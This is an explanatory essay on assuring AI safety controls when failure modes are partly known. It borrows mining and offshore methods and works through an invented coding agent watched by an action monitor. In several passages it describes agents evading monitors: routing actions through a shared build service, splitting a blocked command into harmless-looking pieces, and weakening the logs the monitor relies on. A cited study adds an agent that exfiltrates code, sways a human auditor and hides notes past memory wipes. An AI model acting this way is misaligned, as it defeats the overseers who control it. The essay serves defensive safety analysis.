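# Assuring AI safety controls when their failure modes are only partly known

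## What control assurance is, and the assumption it rests on

Control assurance is the work an organisation does to gain justified confidence that its safety controls are adequate and will stay adequate. Oil companies, mines, nuclear operators, airlines and chemical plants all do some version of it. They need it because severe accidents are rare. A mine that has gone ten years without an explosion may have good ventilation or may just have been lucky. Its managers cannot tell which from the accident record alone, so they examine the controls directly.

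The mining industry has written down most of the vocabulary of control assurance. The *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide*, published in 2015 by the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body of mining companies, defines a hazard as something with the potential for harm. It is typically a source of energy that can do damage if it escapes in an unplanned way, such as methane in a coal seam. A control is an act, an object or a system that people put in place to prevent an unwanted event or to limit its harm. ICMM also requires that someone be able to specify, observe, measure and audit the control's performance. Management plans, training, supervision and written rules fail this test. They may describe controls or help to keep them working, but they do not stop anything by themselves. By the same test, an AI company's published safety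 policy is not a control.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system, or a control on it, can go wrong. For example, a methane sensor is a control that can fail by drifting out of calibration or by hanging in the wrong part of the tunnel. The top event is the moment at which people lose command over the hazard, before any harm occurs. In the coal mine, this might be when methane in a tunnel reaches a concentration that can explode, at which point deaths may still be avoided.

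A bowtie is a diagram of all this, with the top event (ICMM calls it the "unwanted event") in the middle. A line runs in from the left for each cause, such as a fan stopping or a burst of gas from the seam, and a line runs out to the right for each consequence. The controls sit on these lines. Controls on the left, such as ventilation, keep a cause from leading to the top event. Controls on the right limit what follows, as a sensor does when it cuts the electric power before anything can spark. ICMM suggests that a team start with the top event, identify its possible causes and the controls against each, and then consider the worst foreseeable consequences, at first as if no controls existed.

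Assurance is a series of steps that starts from the diagram. The team links each control to the failure modes it must stop, then writes a performance standard, which is a measurable statement of what the control must do, how reliably, and under which conditions. For example, the sensor must cut the power within a stated number of seconds when gas reaches a stated concentration, even when the air is full of dust. Someone then verifies the control by checking whether it meets the standard in practice. Finally, someone reports the result to the people in charge, who can stop work or pay for repairs.

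Each step depends on the one before. The engineer wrote the standard for the failure modes on the list, and the inspector checks the sensor against that standard. If a failure mode is missing from the list, nobody writes a standard for it or tests for it, and the managers read nothing about it. They may well still read, perhaps correctly, that every control meets its standard.

### From an oil platform to a mining guide

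In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. ICMM traces its approach to the British offshore regulations that followed the disaster in the 1990s, particularly the idea of "safety-critical elements", a legally defined set of things on a platform whose condition and performance someone has to examine.

The definition determines what the examiner looks at. The current version is in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), which uses the longer name "safety and environmental-critical elements". The term covers an installation's structure and equipment, or any part of them, expressly including "computer programmes", if the item's failure "could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident" or if one of its purposes is to prevent such an accident or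 limit its effect. Amendments in force since April 2026 extend the regulations to offshore carbon storage and hydrogen production, and the definition still explicitly includes software.

Two features of this law matter for AI. First, its two conditions cover both dangerous equipment and protective equipment, so if a platform operator gave an AI agent command of the valves, both the agent and the software that monitors it could count as critical elements. Second, most of the definition of "major accident" is a list of kinds: fires, explosions, loss of well control, release of dangerous substances, structural damage and diving accidents. The drafters evidently did not trust this list to be complete, so they also included any other event arising from a work activity that kills or seriously injures five or more people, whatever the mechanism.

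Mining adopted the method later. ICMM complained that companies had reduced everyday injuries but rare disasters continued, and that safety plans had become long, unused documents that did not make clear which controls mattered most. In 2015 it responded with critical control management, a nine-step process for identifying the few controls whose absence or failure would significantly raise the risk of a severe event even with the other controls in place, and for monitoring those controls closely.

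1. Plan the process.
2. Identify the severe events (ICMM's term is "material unwanted events").
3. Identify the controls and draw the bowtie.
4. Select the critical controls.
5. Define what each must do, and how to check and report it.
6. Assign an owner to each event, control and check.
7. Adapt the plan to each site.
8. Verify and report.
9. Respond when a critical control underperforms.

Steps 3 to 8 are the chain from control to report. Step 9 may require a team to return to earlier steps and redraw the bowtie. ICMM warns companies that the process will give them oversight of their severe risks but not complete assurance that they control them.

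### The two assumptions

ICMM's *Critical Control Management Implementation Guide*, the companion to the 2015 volume, lists four assumptions behind the process. The first two matter most. One is that the mining industry already knows most of its severe events and the controls for them. The other is that most serious events come from failing to apply known controls effectively, rather than from ignorance of the risk or how to control it. The last two are that people monitor a few controls better than many, and that some controls should be checked more often than others.

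For mining, the first assumption looks sound, and two recent accidents provide a rough check on it. In 2015 ICMM published a table of fifteen typical severe events drawn from the industry's history. *ICMM warns critical control failures driving mining’s deadliest incidents* (Cassels, 2026) reports ICMM's finding that two catastrophes caused a third of all mining deaths in the previous year. According to CIM Magazine's *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls*, one was a fall of ground in Chile that killed six people, and the other was a sudden inrush at a mine in Indonesia that killed seven. The 2015 table lists both kinds of event, under "underground ground control" and "inrush/inundation", so the industry already knew of both hazards. However, two accidents are a small sample, and the headings are broad enough that either could include a new mechanism.

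The second assumption is harder to judge. ICMM supports it by citing investigations, which it says typically find that a site had not put known controls for known risks into effective practice. That may be right, but hindsight could explain some of this pattern. An investigator who arrives with a list of known controls will usually find one that the site applied badly, since hardly any site applies all of them well. A failure mechanism on nobody's list is harder to recognise, even afterwards. So people probably overestimate the share of disasters caused by poor application of known controls, though there is no good way to say by how much.

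The second assumption also depends on the first, so an industry where the first does not hold cannot rely on the second. Poor application of known controls can account for most disasters only if most disasters are of kinds that somebody knows how to control.

ICMM published a new edition of its guide in April 2026. Nkomfe (2026), in *ICMM updates critical control management guide to strengthen mining safety*, describes it as a merger of the two earlier guides that draws on a decade of members' experience. It adds firmer direction on planning, governance and leadership, stronger criteria for selecting and verifying critical controls, assessments of how mature a company's process is, and checks of the company's readiness to start. Canadian Mining Journal's *ICMM unveils updated safety framework for global mining operations* (2026) gives much the same list. Neither account mentions the assumptions,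 so it is unclear whether the new edition still states them. However, ICMM's thinking does not seem to have changed. In the foreword, its chief executive, Rohitesh Dhawan, writes, "We have the knowledge, tools, and above all, dedication to eliminate fatalities", which he could write only if he believed that the industry already knows the dangers and the remedies. CIM Magazine reports that when ICMM commented on the disasters of 2025, it again pointed to failures in a small number of critical controls and to the difficulty of implementing them properly. The additions to the guide fit that diagnosis because they help companies carry out known measures better.

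### Why AI strains the first assumption

Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, work on computer systems that must not fail, such as flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems. They describe a more demanding standard for assurance than ICMM's. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the classical approach requires engineers to have a near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how to be sure of all this. They consider that level of understanding infeasible for AI systems that learn.

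An engineer who builds conventional control software starts from requirements, turns them into a specification and then writes the program. To assure it, in Bloomfield and Rushby's outline, the engineer must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any part of the program not derived from the requirements does no unacceptable harm. A learned system has no such specification. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the system does well on a set of examples, and its builders hope that it will do well on similar ones. The engineer therefore has to watch the system's behaviour and record how it fails, whereas with a conventional program they could go through the specification line by line and ask how each line might go wrong.

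Open-ended use makes the list longer. One requirement is that surplus parts of a program do no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a programmer who needs only the trigonometric functions but has to install a whole mathematical library to get them. Somebody must then show that the rest of the library is harmless. A company that wants only computer code from a general-purpose language model has an extreme version of this problem, because it also installs everything else the model can do, and nobody has an inventory of that. Hazard analysis also depends on assumptions about where the system will operate, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that stating those assumptions is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the engineering effort. Their judgement concerns aircraft and power stations, whose surroundings are fairly stable, whereas an AI agent may get a new task, with new files and new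 tools, every hour.

ICMM tells its members to list failure modes from the history of the site, the company and the wider industry. This is good advice for a coal mine, because methane behaves as it did a century ago. AI developers, however, replace their models every few months. A new model usually shares much of its predecessor's training method, so part of the experience with the old model carries over, but no one can say beforehand which part. A company's well-researched list of failure modes may therefore describe a model it no longer runs.

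The chain is still useful for AI, because many AI failures are now familiar enough to list. For example, the AI incidents of 2026 included misconfigured test environments. These are a clear case of a known control being badly applied, which fits ICMM's second assumption. A company that works through the chain for its listed failures removes real risk, but the finished chain is not evidence about failures that aren't on the list.

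Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to surround the learned component with "guards", simpler systems that engineers build and check in the conventional way, so that the safety of the whole depends on few or no assumptions about the AI. This is attractive because a guard can block an action even if nobody understands why the AI system attempted it. But they acknowledge that many guards need AI themselves. A guard on a self-driving car, for example, has to detect the other cars. For such cases they propose layers, in which a guard that uses some AI gets a simpler guard of its own, and so on down to one that engineers fully understand.

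### A coding agent and the gaps in its list

An invented example helps show where the list can be incomplete. A company runs a coding agent for its own programmers. The agent is a language model that receives a task, writes code, runs commands on the company's machines, reads the results and continues until the task is done. Each task has an authorised scope, which covers the code, test servers and data that the agent may use. The hazard is the agent's ability to act on computers with the access the company has given it. The top event is an action on a system outside the authorised scope.

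The company counts about 200 attempts at such an action each month. Most are mundane, such as when the agent takes a wrong server name from an old document or runs a script that someone once set to use a live database. A successful attempt may have no consequences, or it may lead to the loss of customer records or an intrusion into another firm's computers. The bowtie diagram shows three controls along its lines.

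| Control | Place in the bowtie | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Left, before the top event | Lets the agent's machine connect only to addresses on an approved list |
| Automated monitor of actions | Left, before the top event | Reads each action before it runs, holds back any that looks out of scope and alerts the engineer on duty |
| Stop and revocation | Right, after the top event | The engineer on duty halts the agent and cancels its passwords and access keys |

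The company calls the last of these its stop procedure. Under ICMM's test, the control is what the engineer does, not the written procedure, so assurance has to check whether somebody actually stops the agent soon enough.

This case differs from most industrial ones in the number of attempts. A fire detector on a platform may go years without a fire, while the controls on the left face attempts every day. This gives the company plenty of evidence about the controls but leaves little room for error. If they stop 99 attempts in 100, two get through each month.

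When people say that the failures of AI are "not fully known", they may mean any of three things. The first is that the AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed. The company's bowtie has lines for wrong server names, stale scripts, and instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document the agent reads. Suppose it has no line for the agent sending a request to a shared build service, which is within its scope, and the service carrying out the action on an outside system. The network isolation lets the request through because the agent connected only to an approved address, and the request looks ordinary to the monitor. The attempt is also missing from the 200, because the company can count only the attempts it knows how to recognise. A missing cause matters less for direct connections to unapproved addresses, because network isolation stops them all, whatever led the agent to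 try. The company can therefore tolerate an incomplete list of causes for direct connections, but it needs to know every route by which the agent's actions can reach an outside system.

Saying that failure modes are "partly known" may instead mean that a control can fail in ways nobody has listed. Every new control adds hazards of its own. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an engineer who cannot remove the risk of fire adds a system to put fires out, and then has to consider how that system can fail. A bowtie is a poor place to look for such failures, because ICMM defines a cause as a reason for the unwanted event "other than the failure of a control". A team that follows the guide therefore draws no line for a broken control and has to deal with it later, when it sets standards and plans its checks. For valves and fans, engineers can look for failures in decades of maintenance records.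 The network isolation at least has a specification, and an engineer can compare the approved list with what the equipment really lets through. Unlisted failures are harder to find in the monitor if, as is likely, it is itself a language model, because its behaviour is learned and changes when its developer updates it. It might, for example, give too little weight to the end of a very long command, and the company would find out only when the out-of-scope part came last and the monitor missed it.

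Or they may mean that the agent and its controls can interact in ways nobody has listed, causing failures even when each works as described. Suppose the monitor judges each action against a log of the agent's earlier actions. A programmer asks the agent to reduce storage costs, which is a legitimate task within its scope, and the agent shortens the time for which the server keeps its logs. From then on the monitor judges actions against half the record. Testers who examined the agent and the monitor separately, giving the monitor a full log, would find no fault in either. Something similar can happen without any change to the equipment. If the monitor holds back a command, the agent may reach the same result through four smaller commands that each look harmless. Here the hazard has changed its behaviour in response to the control, which a team whose experience is with methane has had little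 reason to look for.

Adding another control is sometimes the right way to deal with the first two kinds of omission, but it adds to the third kind. One agent and three controls make six pairs in which an interaction could arise. A fourth control raises that to ten, not counting interactions among three or more of them.

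## Listing failure modes and estimating what the list misses

The company with the coding agent knows that its list of failure modes has gaps. It could ask its engineers to think of more, and AI developers mostly do something similar. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that their published safety policies mention "workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting" but no systematic method. Workshops are sensible, but afterwards nobody can say which parts of the system the experts skipped. In older industries, teams work through the system in a fixed order. A team that goes through the parts one by one overlooks different things from a team that goes through the commands.

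### Going through the parts and the functions

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each component of a system can fail and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes this as working bottom-up from known failure modes. For the coding agent, one row of the analysis would cover the program that runs the monitor. If that program crashes, the agent's actions either wait until the monitor is back or run unread, and the team has to record which. If they run unread, the crash silently removes one of the two controls meant to prevent the top event. Another row would cover the service that alerts the engineer on duty. A team that has to fill in a row for every component is unlikely to forget these dull questions.

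In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) considers FMEA unsuitable for AI because it comes from hardware engineering. Hardware parts break at random, at rates engineers have measured, whereas software fails systematically, because of design flaws that only a change to the design can remove. Khlaaf adds that a team that looks only at parts will miss system-level failures.

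The company therefore should not write a failure rate beside "monitor overlooks an out-of-scope action", as it might for a pump, but it can still use the rows as a checklist. The missing system-level failures are a more serious problem. When the agent reaches an outside system through the shared build service, every component works, so an FMEA team would have no row for that failure.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry and starts from what each part of a process is supposed to do. The team combines each function with guide words such as "no", "more", "part of", "late" and "other than", and asks whether the resulting deviation could happen and what would follow. The monitor's function is to read each action before it runs and hold back any that looks out of scope. "Late" suggests a monitor that finishes reading after the command has run. "Part of" suggests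 one that skips the end of a long command. "More" suggests one that holds back so many actions that tired engineers begin to approve whatever it sends them. A team looking only for broken parts might not count this last case as a failure.

A HAZOP guide word such as "more" has to be applied to an intended function. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP for AI agents because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent and makes no provision for an adversary. The lack of intent is a real difficulty, because a general-purpose model has many abilities that nobody asked for, and guide words can't be applied to those. HAZOP suits the monitor better because somebody decided what the monitor is for. The company could reasonably use HAZOP on its controls and look for another method for the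 agent.

### Going through the commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the usual candidate for listing failure modes. Nancy Leveson's *STPA Handbook* starts from the premise that unsafe interactions among components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. John Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) adds flawed assumptions and missing design requirements to the causes that a team can find with STPA.

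An STPA team takes four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which is a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back.
3. Go through the commands and ask when each would be unsafe.
4. Work out scenarios in which those unsafe cases would come about.

STPA practitioners call every such command a "control action", even when it has nothing to do with safety, so they use "control" much more broadly than ICMM does.

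In the company's control structure, a programmer gives the agent a task, and the agent sends commands to the company's machines. The monitor holds back some of these commands and alerts the engineer on duty, who can stop the agent. The table shows the third step applied to one command, the engineer's order to halt the agent and cancel its keys.

| Question about the stop order | An unsafe case |
|---|---|
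| When is it unsafe not to give it? | The agent is changing records on a system outside its scope, and the engineer lets it run |
| When is it unsafe to give it? | The agent is halfway through moving customer records, and stopping it leaves some of them in neither database |
| When is the timing or order unsafe? | The engineer halts the agent but cancels its keys an hour later, and meanwhile a script that the agent started goes on using them |
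| When does the stop end too soon or last too long? | The engineer restores the keys before anybody has found that script |

Even this small exercise corrects the bowtie, which showed stopping the agent only as a way to limit harm. The customer records show that stopping it can also cause harm. The question about duration shows how much the results depend on the analysts, since STPA teams can answer the same questions differently. Carlucci and colleagues left that column empty for all seven commands in their analysis, as if stopping an agent were instantaneous, while Mylius includes a shutdown that lasts too long. Neither published table includes restoring the agent's access too early.

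In the fourth step, the team looks for causes by tracing the loop from the person who gives the command to the thing that should obey it. Suppose a stop order comes too late or doesn't stop the work. The engineer may have seen the alert but needed a manager's permission to act. The alert may have sat in a queue behind a hundred false ones. The order may have gone out in time but had no effect because the agent still held a temporary pass issued before the engineer cancelled its keys. Or the agent may have stopped after handing its job to the build service, which ran it.

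With that last possibility, the team has found the route missing from the company's bowtie. This is encouraging, but anyone who invents an example can choose the result. Analyses of systems that other people designed are better evidence.

### Two trials on AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to a safety case sketch published by Tomek Korbak and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The sketch concerns an agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out secret code. The safeguards include two monitoring models, a human auditor and a routine that wipes the agent's memory. Mylius listed six kinds of loss and started from 18 hazards, then narrowed the analysis to cases where secret data is sent directly to outsiders. He drew the control structure and traced four unsafe control actions back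 to possible causes.

In the first of the four scenarios, the security team detects an attempt to send code out, but shutdown is delayed because an urgent project is under way and the team has no authority to overrule the research managers. In the second, a memory wipe fails because of a software bug, and nothing checks whether the wipe worked. In the third, the agent persuades the human auditor that a malicious piece of work is harmless. It can do so because it has a way to communicate with the auditor, and because the company does not rotate its auditors, which lets the agent build a relationship with one of them. In the fourth, the agent carries information past each wipe by encoding notes to itself in small changes to files it is allowed to edit.

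Only the bug is an ordinary component failure. The other three causes depend on managers, an auditor's psychology, and a permission that works as its designers intended. Mylius concludes that the analysis made explicit several causes that a full safety case should address, and this seems right. But the comparison is a weak test of the method, because Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius concedes that another systematic method might have found much the same things. A better test would have given the system to a second team with equal time and no method, which Mylius did not do.

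Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Google says that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The incidents were real, which counts in the trial's favour, but Google made this judgement in hindsight.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a case much like the invented company's, a coding agent at work inside a frontier AI developer. They based their generic developer on public documents, mainly companies' safety policies, risk reports and descriptions of how they monitor their agents. Besides FMEA and HAZOP, they rejected the bowtie, partly because it needs an identifiable triggering event. A developer might lose control of its own code gradually, over months, with no single moment to put in the middle of the diagram. This is a fair objection to using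 bowties for every AI risk, but it applies less to the company's top event, an action outside the authorised scope, which happens at a particular moment.

The study combined STPA with two related methods. One of them, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a way of checking a written plan for missing responsibilities. The developers' documents were fairly detailed on monitoring and access limits but gave little detail on who is in charge. They name nobody to carry out four important actions, including pausing or restricting a model. They give a named officer the power to expand a model's use inside the company before an audit is complete, but give nobody a matching power to reduce it. Developers may well have filled these gaps internally, but an outsider cannot tell.

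The STPA part covered seven commands and produced 22 unsafe versions of them. A language model then generated about 250 scenarios that could lead to these unsafe versions, and a separate instance of the model grouped the scenarios into roughly 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues single out scenarios in which a stop order arrives after the harm is done, because the approval was slow or the warning was late. This is a realistic worry, since both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session only after the session has ended.

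The most original results came from the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts look for ordinary variations in people's work that add up to harm although nothing has failed. Four patterns emerged:

- Exceptions to the rules accumulate, somebody deletes monitoring rules that never fire, and reviewers face more code every month, so several controls weaken together under the same pressures.
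- A new model arrives overnight while the monitor is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and then check the code against the explanation when they should be judging it independently.

A team that examines the agent and its controls separately misses interactions of this kind. Carlucci and colleagues stress that tests of the model alone would not have revealed any of their findings, which is true almost by definition because the findings concern the organisation around the model. More importantly, nobody has yet confirmed that the patterns occur. FRAM is meant for people who can watch the work being done, and the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. To their credit, they report discarding two further patterns,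 one of them because the developer's existing controls made it unrealistic.

### Going ahead with a gap in the list

However many methods the company uses, its list will miss some failure modes, and it still has to decide whether to run the agent. Carmakers face the same decision with automated driving, and the standard they use is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, because the designers specified the wrong behaviour or a working part does not perform well enough. For example, an automatic brake might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian. McDermid and colleagues point out that safety engineers had long assumed a system working as intended was safe. McDermid and colleagues also think that AI developers' safety policies, like ISO 21448, are largely about intended function.

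ISO sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the engineers know of a scenario and whether the car is hazardous in it.

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | They keep the evidence | They change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Engineers do not know the scenario | There is nothing to fix, though nobody can count on it | They search for such scenarios, to move them into the row above |

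The search for unsafe scenarios never finishes, so the ISO standard needs a rule for stopping. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the carmaker can stop only after proving that the car behaves safely in the known scenarios and showing that the likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe ones is low enough. The standard has a separate clause for evaluating each requirement.

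The rule limits how often a car meets unknown hazards without limiting how many exist. A car might be acceptable even if there were thousands, provided that together they came up only once in a billion kilometres. This makes the task feasible, because engineers can estimate the rate of encounters from test driving but can't count hazards they haven't seen. The estimate is reliable only if the roads the car later drives on are like those in the test.

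Carmakers can also reduce the number of unknown failure modes by allowing the automation to run only on motorways or only in daylight. Khlaaf recommends that AI developers borrow this idea and write down the conditions under which a system is meant to operate. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no such boundary, and so many possible uses that their risks are intractable to assess. The company could confine its agent to a few code repositories and cut it off from the build service. This would make the agent less useful, but it would remove failure modes that nobody has identified, which listing cannot do.

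Nuclear engineers are less hopeful about estimating what their analyses miss. In its guidance document NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission separates "completeness uncertainty" from uncertainty about numbers, such as how often a pump fails, and uncertainty about models, such as how a reactor core heats up. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the risk analysis leaves out. When analysts knowingly leave something out, such as earthquakes, they can make a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions to see whether the omission could change the decision. No calculation covers what nobody has thought of, so for that the regulator relies on safety margins, several layers of protection and monitoring of the plant's performance.

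The company can copy the distinction with little effort by keeping a second list, of things it decided not to analyse. For example, it may have ignored the programmer who deliberately misuses the agent. Writing this down lets a manager disagree with the decision, and lets anyone who reads the bowtie a year later see that the omission was not an oversight.

### Estimating the gap from two lists

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts working from the same documents would have identified different hazards. Such variation is normal for these methods, and it is useful because the differences between two lists give some information about what both are missing.

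Biologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later they catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carries a mark, they infer that they marked about half the fish in the lake. The technique is called capture-recapture, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults a code review has missed.

Suppose that one team at the company lists 40 failure modes, that another team, working separately, lists 30, and that 20 modes appear on both lists. The team with 40 found 20 of the other team's 30, or two-thirds. If it finds failure modes in general at that rate, then its 40 are two-thirds of all there are:

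total ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different modes, which leaves about 10 that neither team found. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. Its standard error is about five, so the true number missed could be close to zero or as high as 20.

The arithmetic assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure mode is about equally easy to find. Teams that think alike because they have read the same incident reports are not independent. Both list wrong server names and stale scripts, and both overlook the build service. This increases the overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate of what is missing. With 25 shared modes instead of 20, the formula gives a total of 48, of which the teams have found 45, so only three seem to be missing. If the shorter list lay entirely inside the longer one, as it would if one team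 had copied from the other, nothing would seem to be missing.

The error is larger if there are failure modes that neither team could have thought of. Suppose there are 40 of these on top of the 60. The true total is then 100, but every number the company can see stays the same.

The estimate could also be too high if one team concentrated on the network and the other on the monitor, because their lists would share few entries. But people in one company, with similar training, are more likely to think alike than to concentrate on different parts of the system, so the company should treat the 10 as a minimum. The exercise is more useful if the teams are as different as possible, for example if one uses FMEA and the other STPA, or if one comes from outside the company. Having a language model write both lists would defeat the purpose, because two runs of the same model would probably skew in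 the same direction. Carlucci and colleagues warn that their own use of a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

The estimate also depends on when two entries count as the same failure mode. In the study of the coding agent, 250 narrow scenarios became about 30 broad types. Two teams that compared lists of narrow scenarios would find few exact matches and conclude that they had missed a great deal. If they grouped the same scenarios into broad types, nearly everything would match and they would conclude that they had missed little, without having learned anything new about the system. The company has to fix the level of detail before the teams start, or it will be tempted to choose the one that gives the more favorable estimate.

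### Estimating the gap from past failures

A company that already has a log of failures can use a different estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose the company sorts 200 failures into kinds and finds that 12 of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

12 / 200 = 6%

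This is because each of the 12 one-off failures, but none of the remaining 188, would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 199. Those 12 are 6% of the 200, so if the next failure comes from the same source, it should have about a 6% chance of being new. This estimate could easily be wrong by several percentage points because there are so few one-off kinds.

ISO's rule for cars calls for this sort of quantity, the chance of encountering something unknown. The invented company sees about 200 out-of-scope attempts a month. If it treats each as a failure and finds 12 kinds that occur only once, it should expect about 12 attempts next month of kinds that are absent from this month's log. It can update the figure as it counts new kinds of failure in live use.

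However, the estimate does not show how harmful a new kind of failure would be. It could be as minor as a misspelt server name or as serious as an intrusion into another firm's network. The log also omits failures that pass through the build service, so they are counted in neither the 12 nor the 200. The 6% is therefore only the chance of a new kind among the failures the company can notice.

Both estimates assume a stable population of failure modes, but AI developers keep changing it. When the company replaces the model behind its agent, the two teams' lists and the 6% still describe the old model. The company should restart the count with each new model, although this leaves it with the least evidence when the model is least familiar.

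An adversary makes these estimates even less reliable. Good-Turing treats the next failure as a random draw from the same source as the earlier ones. But an outsider who hides instructions in documents for the agent to read will keep trying until something works, and that is likely to be something the company did not foresee. An agent that adapts to its monitor can have the same effect, for example by splitting a blocked command into four harmless-looking ones. The chance that the next successful attempt is of a new kind may then be far above 6%. The teams' capture-recapture estimate of 10 missing modes may still be right, but those modes are no longer a small part of the danger if somebody is looking for them. FRAM has the same weakness, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best and that nothing is deliberately working against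 the controls.

The two estimates take little effort and are well worth making for accidental failures of a model that will stay in service for some time. Against an adversary, the company, like the nuclear regulator, has to rely on controls that work whatever the cause of the failure, such as network isolation, which blocks direct connections to unapproved addresses.

### What AI developers promise to look for

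A developer can also have people search for risks that nobody has identified yet, but hardly any developers commit to this in their published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion covers the search for unknown risks before a model's release. To score well on it, a company has to commit to such a search by its own staff and by outsiders, and explain why their time, access and expertise are adequate. Nine companies scored 0%. NVIDIA and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 7%, and Amazon scored highest, at 10%.

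Scores in this rating are generally low, with a median of 18% overall. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 10% on the search for unknown risks, so a developer that wanted to improve its search would have no good example among its competitors to copy. Scores for finding new risks after release are somewhat better. Meta and Cohere scored 50% and G42 25%, while the other nine companies scored 10% or less.

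Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had published, so a developer that searches hard but says little about it would score badly. They note that Anthropic described this kind of open-ended testing in 2022 but got no credit because the practice does not appear in its policy. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it replaced that policy in February 2026. But ignorance of the problem does not explain the zeros. An early version of OpenAI's policy provided for a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk and admitted that the existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". The later version, which Stelling and colleagues rated 0%, contains no such commitment.

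## Choosing the critical controls and tying them to failures

After listing failure modes, a company still has to work out which of its safety measures would stop them. Most organisations have more measures than they can monitor closely, and many of these do not directly stop a failure. ICMM therefore has a team discard the measures that are not controls, then choose the few controls whose loss would matter most.

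### What counts as a control

ICMM counts a measure as a control only if it meets three conditions. It must be a human act, an object, or a system that combines the two. It must prevent an unwanted event or limit the harm. People must also be able to specify, observe, measure and audit its performance.

The implementation guide follows a case company, East Coast Coal, as it applies these questions to underground fires and coal dust explosions. Its working group of ventilation experts, electrical engineers and safety staff came up with over 60 possible controls. These ranged from specific equipment, such as water sprays on the head of the shearer (the machine that cuts the coal), to broad categories such as "ventilation system" and "inspections".

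According to ICMM, the group then wrote its own questions to shorten the list, asking whether each candidate was really an inspection, a form of training, a whole system or a plan. A pressure relief valve is a control, but inspecting it only shows whether it will work. Listing training would clutter every line of the bowtie, because nearly every control needs competent people. The maintenance system covered thousands of items, so the group had to ask which of them actually prevented a fire. The group also removed the plan for managing spontaneous combustion, because a plan may contain controls but is not one itself. It is easy to cross off a plan and forget the controls in it. The emergency response plan was too general to be a critical control, but some specific part of it might be one.

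AI developers' safety measures are just as mixed. The table applies ICMM's questions to five common ones.

| Measure | Is it a control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a model | No | It stops nobody, though suspending a customer who breaks it would be a control |
| Refusal training, which adjusts a model so that it declines harmful requests | The training is not, but the refusals are a weak control | A refusal can prevent harm, but the developer can measure refusals only on requests that somebody thought to try |
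| Output classifier, a second model that reads the first one's answers and blocks harmful ones | Yes | It acts on every answer, and testers can count the harmful ones it misses |
| Access limits on the data, tools and machines a model can use | Yes | An engineer can write down what the limits allow and check that they hold |
| Red-team exercise, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses | No | It is an inspection of the controls |

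Refusal training is the hard case. Training is not a control by ICMM's test, so we apply the test to the model's refusal instead. The refusal passes the first two questions if we treat the model as an object, but it only partly passes the third. A developer can count refusals on 10,000 test requests, but that count doesn't measure how often the model would refuse requests outside the test.

An output classifier is also a learned system, so it has some of the same weakness, but it is separate from the model it checks. One fault in a model can cause both the harmful answer and the failure to refuse, while a separate classifier may still block the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, complain that the AI safety frameworks they examined reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. The complaint is somewhat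 dated, because Anthropic and OpenAI now describe separate monitoring of their agents, but it still applies to any developer that relies mainly on refusals.

### Which controls are critical

Even after discarding everything that is not a control, a team usually has too many to watch closely. ICMM's guides offer several questions for choosing the critical ones:

- Is it the only control, or would another back it up?
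- Does it work independently of the others?
- Does it deal with several causes or several consequences?
- Would its loss raise the risk significantly even with the others in place?

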